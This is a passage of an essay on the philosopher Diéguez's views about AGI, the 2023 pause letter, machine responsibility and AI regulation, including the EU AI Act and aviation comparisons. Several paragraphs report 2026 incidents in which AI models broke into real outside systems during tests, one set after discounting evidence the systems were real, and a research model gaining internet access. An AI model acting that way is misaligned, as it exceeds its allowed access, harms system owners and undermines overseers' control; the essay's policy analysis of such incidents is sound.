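Hassabis also agrees with Diéguez that current models fall short. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports his view that AGI, unlike them, would be able to think consistently and propose original ideas. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity. Diéguez could still ask whether a system that passed the test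 understood gravity, so even a correct forecast by Hassabis might not settle the matter for Diéguez.

Doubts that AI can have original ideas are hardest to defend in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. A month earlier, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had posted solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. In his essay of about 2016, Diéguez quoted Floridi's remark that we had no idea how to begin building a true AI. Companies now have a method that keeps producing more capable systems, though nobody has shown that it leads to general AI.

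His question about whether AGI deserves so much effort has held up better. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers dispute both the scientific standing of claims about AGI and the motives behind them, and disagree about what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. The energy argument is harder to assess, because Diéguez gives no figures. The data centres that train ever larger models also run the medical applications he welcomes, so he can't attribute all their electricity use to the pursuit of AGI.

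Some evidence for the warnings about losing control has also appeared since he wrote. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models were working on tasks that people had given them, and superintelligence isn't needed to explain what happened. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that AI systems aren't going rogue but still pose risks, and these cases fit that description. They are weak evidence that AI will cause extinction, but fairly good evidence that developers can't always keep present systems within intended limits. That claim is smaller than Yudkowsky's and doesn't depend on predictions.

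Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a moderate position that doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly and so determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how institutions could make trials faster without making them less safe.

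Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The proofs of 2026 can be checked, so they don't show that AI can do everything a human mind does. The gap may close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

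They agree with Diéguez that many AI company leaders ignore everything that might slow AI's effects. But they find the same assumption in some of the industry's strongest critics, who think that slowing AI's progress is the main way to keep society safe. This account would suit Diéguez better than his doubts about feasibility, because it would let him expect a near future much like the present even if the mathematical results keep coming.

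It has a weak point, because slow institutions delay the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, but someone can use a model to break into a company's computers without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues respond by making resilience central, so that society can withstand harmful uses of AI as well as try to prevent them.

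## What he wants regulation to control, and the question of a pause

### The pause letter

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the letter. The laboratories would use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts could check. If the laboratories refused to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose one.

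Terrasa reported in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) that the first 3,000 or so signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Within days the number had passed 5,500, according to El Mercurio de Antofagasta.

Spanish experts disagreed about the pause more than about the need for rules. Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Carles Sierra, who directs the AI institute of Spain's national research council, both signed the call for a pause. Cortés told Terrasa to imagine someone leaving a thousand uncertified cars around Madrid for anyone of any age to drive without a licence. Sierra complained that companies were releasing a new version to everybody about once a month, whereas a medicine must first pass three phases of clinical trials. But he told the agency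 reporter that he wanted regulation, not prohibition.

José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines, shared the worry but wanted lawmakers to speed up rather than scientists to stop. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI in Granada, compared fear of superintelligence to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and suspected that some of the companies behind the letter were losing the race. That suspicion fits at least Musk, who had registered his own AI company the same month.

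Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS research centre in Alicante, argued against the letter at more length in El País. In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she wrote that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that nobody could say which systems were more powerful. She also argued that six months was far too short, since Europe had already spent over two years on its AI law. Her main complaint was that the signatories worried about a hypothetical superintelligence and passed over real harms, such as invasions of privacy, discrimination and low pay for the workers who label training data.

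The point about time can be used to argue for a longer pause as well as for no pause. Oliver also overstated what the signatories left out. They did ask whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda and falsehood, which was already a harm in 2023. She was right that they said little about the workers.

### What Diéguez might have thought of it

Four months after the letter, Diéguez (2023) published an essay in Letras Libres on whether machines can be morally responsible for what they do, but he doesn't mention the letter there. Universidad de Málaga's *Memoria de actividades* (2023) lists two other articles by him that year, one on science and philosophy and one on the future of the philosophy of science. His view of the pause therefore has to be inferred.

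Most of the evidence suggests that his view is close to Oliver's. In the 2023 essay he says that general AI is neither easy nor foreseeable, and that campaigning now for machines that might one day suffer is wasted effort. He is more interested in care robots and self-driving cars, which already need ethical guidelines. Universidad de Málaga's *Memoria de actividades* (2024) includes an article by him whose title translates as "Let's take AI seriously (and leave aside the myth of the singularity)".

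But in his essay of about 2016 he had gone further than the letter's six-month pause and recommended giving up general AI permanently. He would probably have agreed with the letter's statement that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, and disliked much of the rest, including Musk's signature.

The 2023 essay is more useful on who should answer when an AI system does damage. Diéguez separates moral responsibility from legal responsibility. A parliament can make a machine legally responsible, as it does with companies, but moral responsibility requires free will and awareness. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed as a compromise that a machine might be accountable for its actions without being morally responsible for them. Diéguez explains the difference with the example of a minor who takes the family car and crashes it. The minor is responsible, but the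 parents have to answer to the authorities.

He sides instead with the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing and can't form values. He concludes that as long as this is true, people are responsible, however indirectly. For an autonomous weapon, those people could be the engineers who designed it, the soldiers who used it and the politicians who approved it. He also reports the criticism that blaming machines is a clumsy way to excuse companies.

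In summer 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems. The company found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and that a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. On Diéguez's view, the models' behaviour may explain the damage, but the company has to answer for it. His list of responsible people is less help to a court, because a law has to name someone in advance, and when everyone from engineer to minister is partly responsible, each can blame the others.

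### His case for regulation

In November 2025, Diéguez told Catalán that governments regulate every powerful technology, and that very strict rules have helped aviation rather than hurt it. He sees the same in cars, medicines, biotechnology and gene editing, and asks why AI should be an exception. Without rules, he argues, people like Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, will decide how AI develops and what it is for, and so what the economy will look like in the coming years. He thinks the European law is a model and much of the criticism of it is unfair. The United States stopped its own efforts after Donald Trump's election, but he expects it will have to regulate too.

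The harms Diéguez names are all happening now. Drawing on Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power*, he says technology companies violate people's privacy. He says they also violate people's right to good information and steal the work of the authors whom their models then replace. He wants citizens to be combative about these violations without trying to abolish AI.

He supports this with Ortega's idea of a crisis of desires. Ortega's example was a newly rich man who can buy anything but wants nothing in particular, so he looks at what other people want and buys a car, a player piano and a phonograph. If people are just as unsure what they want from AI, the companies that sell it will readily suggest what to want.

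Diéguez also draws on Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who coined the term "technological somnambulism". Winner complained that people think of a technology as a tool they can pick up and put down, and so sleepwalk through the changes it makes to their lives. Diéguez uses the term a little differently, to mean leaving the great decisions about human life to an elite. Inattention to technology's effects and elite control of these decisions can each occur without the other.

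Ortega and Winner both give good reasons for the public to think about ends, but they don't show that regulation would make people do so. A parliament could prohibit every harm on Diéguez's list and leave people as unsure as before about what AI is for. Degli Esposti (2026), in *Automatización y autonomía moral*, says developers and users themselves should consider which desires they want AI to fulfil. Diéguez recommends reading philosophy of technology and points out that laws, schools and other institutions have done as much for human welfare as machines have, but he doesn't say which institution should find out what people want from AI.

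### Whether AI is like aviation

The history of aviation supports him. The industry asked for the first US air safety law, passed in 1926, because few people would buy tickets for planes that often crashed.

The method behind aviation safety is harder to copy. For a large airliner, regulators want any catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

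Nobody can do this for a language model, because its billions of weights aren't separate parts with known failure rates. Developers have to test the whole model. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Three million tests without a dangerous answer therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than once in a million requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily.

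Even that calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use. Some users work hard to get dangerous answers from a model, whereas passengers rarely try to make a plane crash. A model can also gain new abilities when someone connects it to new tools.

Sierra's comparison with medicines fits better. Regulators often approve a drug without fully understanding how it works. They rely on evidence from trials, approve the drug for particular illnesses, and keep watching for side effects after it goes on sale. A regulator could treat a model the same way, approving it for sorting X-rays before approving it for prescribing drugs. This works when someone applies for approval of a particular use, but it works poorly for a chatbot, because people can ask it about their X-rays whether or not anyone has approved that use.

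The comparison shows that strict rules can coexist with a thriving industry. That is enough for Diéguez to answer people who say that regulation always ruins technology, though it doesn't prove that any particular set of rules will be harmless. Biotechnology is an awkward example for him because, after decades of strict European rules and public opposition, the continent's farmers grow just one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, most of it in Spain.

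Diéguez deals with the argument about lost innovation mainly in Thiel's version, as a sympathetic commentator explains it. Thiel thinks democracies are too sentimental to resist the fear of technology, so they will regulate AI until they lose innovation and growth, and freedom with them. There is evidence for a more modest version of the argument, though Thiel's is easy to dismiss as ideology. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones arriving. Some of those apps no doubt depended on personal data, which Diéguez objects to, but others may have belonged to small developers who couldn't afford a lawyer.

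### What the European law covers

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Developers of general-purpose models, including the models behind ChatGPT, have also had duties since August 2025.

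The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the same month as Diéguez's interview, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies, and the technical standards for complying weren't ready. Some of the people who wrote the law, which Diéguez treats as a model, had evidently come to agree with critics he considers unfair.

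The Act also does less about the harms he lists than he suggests. Privacy is mostly covered by the older data protection law, which Italy used to block ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. On information, the Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes, but a false answer from a chatbot can be legal.

The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training material and respect authors' copyright opt-outs. Under European law, authors who haven't opted out generally can't object if the developer had lawful access to their work, which means much of what Diéguez calls stealing is allowed. American courts haven't settled the matter. Two California judges accepted AI training as fair use in June 2025, as The Rio Times reported in November 2026, while Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for 1.5 billion dollars. The Act doesn't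 stop publishers from replacing illustrators with AI models.

The Act gives more attention to dangerous capabilities, which Diéguez leaves off his list. Developers of the largest models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while a model with 120 billion weights trained on the same text would exceed it.

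This partly answers Oliver's question about what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, since officials can count operations without knowing what a model can do. But the count measures computation rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation. The Commission can add smaller models to the group when it has reason to.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. The exemption makes sense for a toy or a lift, which can't hurt the public while it is still in the workshop. Rules written to prevent the harms Diéguez describes would cover a chatbot that leaks medical records, but could easily miss a model that does damage before anyone sells it.

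### Containing Silicon Valley

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar called for the containment of AI. Diéguez answers that containing Silicon Valley is more urgent and easier, and cites the American AI expert Gary Marcus, who has written a book about how to do it. He admits that reducing the political power of big companies is difficult, but says it is not impossible.

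Diéguez has a point that companies are easier to control than AI models. A company has an address, accounts and executives who can go to prison, while a model is a file, and nobody can recall the copies once someone has published its weights. Companies also decide how much testing a model gets before release, so controlling them is one way of controlling AI.

It can't be the only way, because the best openly published models now come from China and are only some months behind. Pablo Jarillo-Herrero, an MIT scientist who signed the pause letter, told El Mercurio de Antofagasta that a nuclear bomb needs equipment and materials that even governments can't easily get, while anyone with a few computers can use AI. Diéguez reports Suleyman and Bhaskar's warning that an AI well short of superintelligence might help someone build a biological weapon. That danger comes from the user, so it would remain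 even if every executive in California behaved well.

Diéguez also wants both strict rules and less power for large companies, and these aims can conflict. If a law required tests that cost 20 million dollars, a company with yearly revenue of 20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of 100 million would spend 20% and might sell itself to the larger company. Breaking up the large companies could have the opposite problem, because more companies would then compete in what Sierra called an arms race. A threshold like the European one helps because it spares companies that train only small models.

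### When the companies asked for rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the clearest exception to Diéguez's description of magnates who reject all regulation. In November 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", a plan for legislation. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had backed his September call for a slowdown, though that doesn't commit them to every measure in the plan.

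David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit, as Axios reported in December 2026. Diéguez has distrusted these companies for years and could easily say the same. The worry is fair for compulsory testing, as the 20 million dollars showed, but less convincing for the 90-day waiting period. That would set back the leading company most, since its rivals are only months behind and it would lose a large part of its lead.

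The rules American companies now have are weaker. Under an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six companies voluntarily committed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. In November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." Diéguez's prediction that the United States would have to regulate AI has not come true so far, and the government is resisting rules that some of the magnates he discusses are asking for.

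The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. American regulators let Boeing do much of the plane's safety certification itself. One crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Regulators then grounded the plane worldwide, which also bears on the pause letter. In the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had fixed the fault and the regulator had approved the repair. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It says it now trains such models without live internet access.

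A grounding avoids several of the Spanish objections to the letter. It starts with a known fault in a known product, so nobody has to define "more powerful than GPT-4", and it lasts as long as the repair takes instead of an arbitrary six months. It still depends on someone noticing the fault in time. Anyone who wants governments to treat AI like aviation, as Diéguez does, should accept that governments need the power to ground AI systems. Under the European law, the Commission can have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn from the market, but it has no general power to stop a company from training one. Amodei's plan would give the American government that power.
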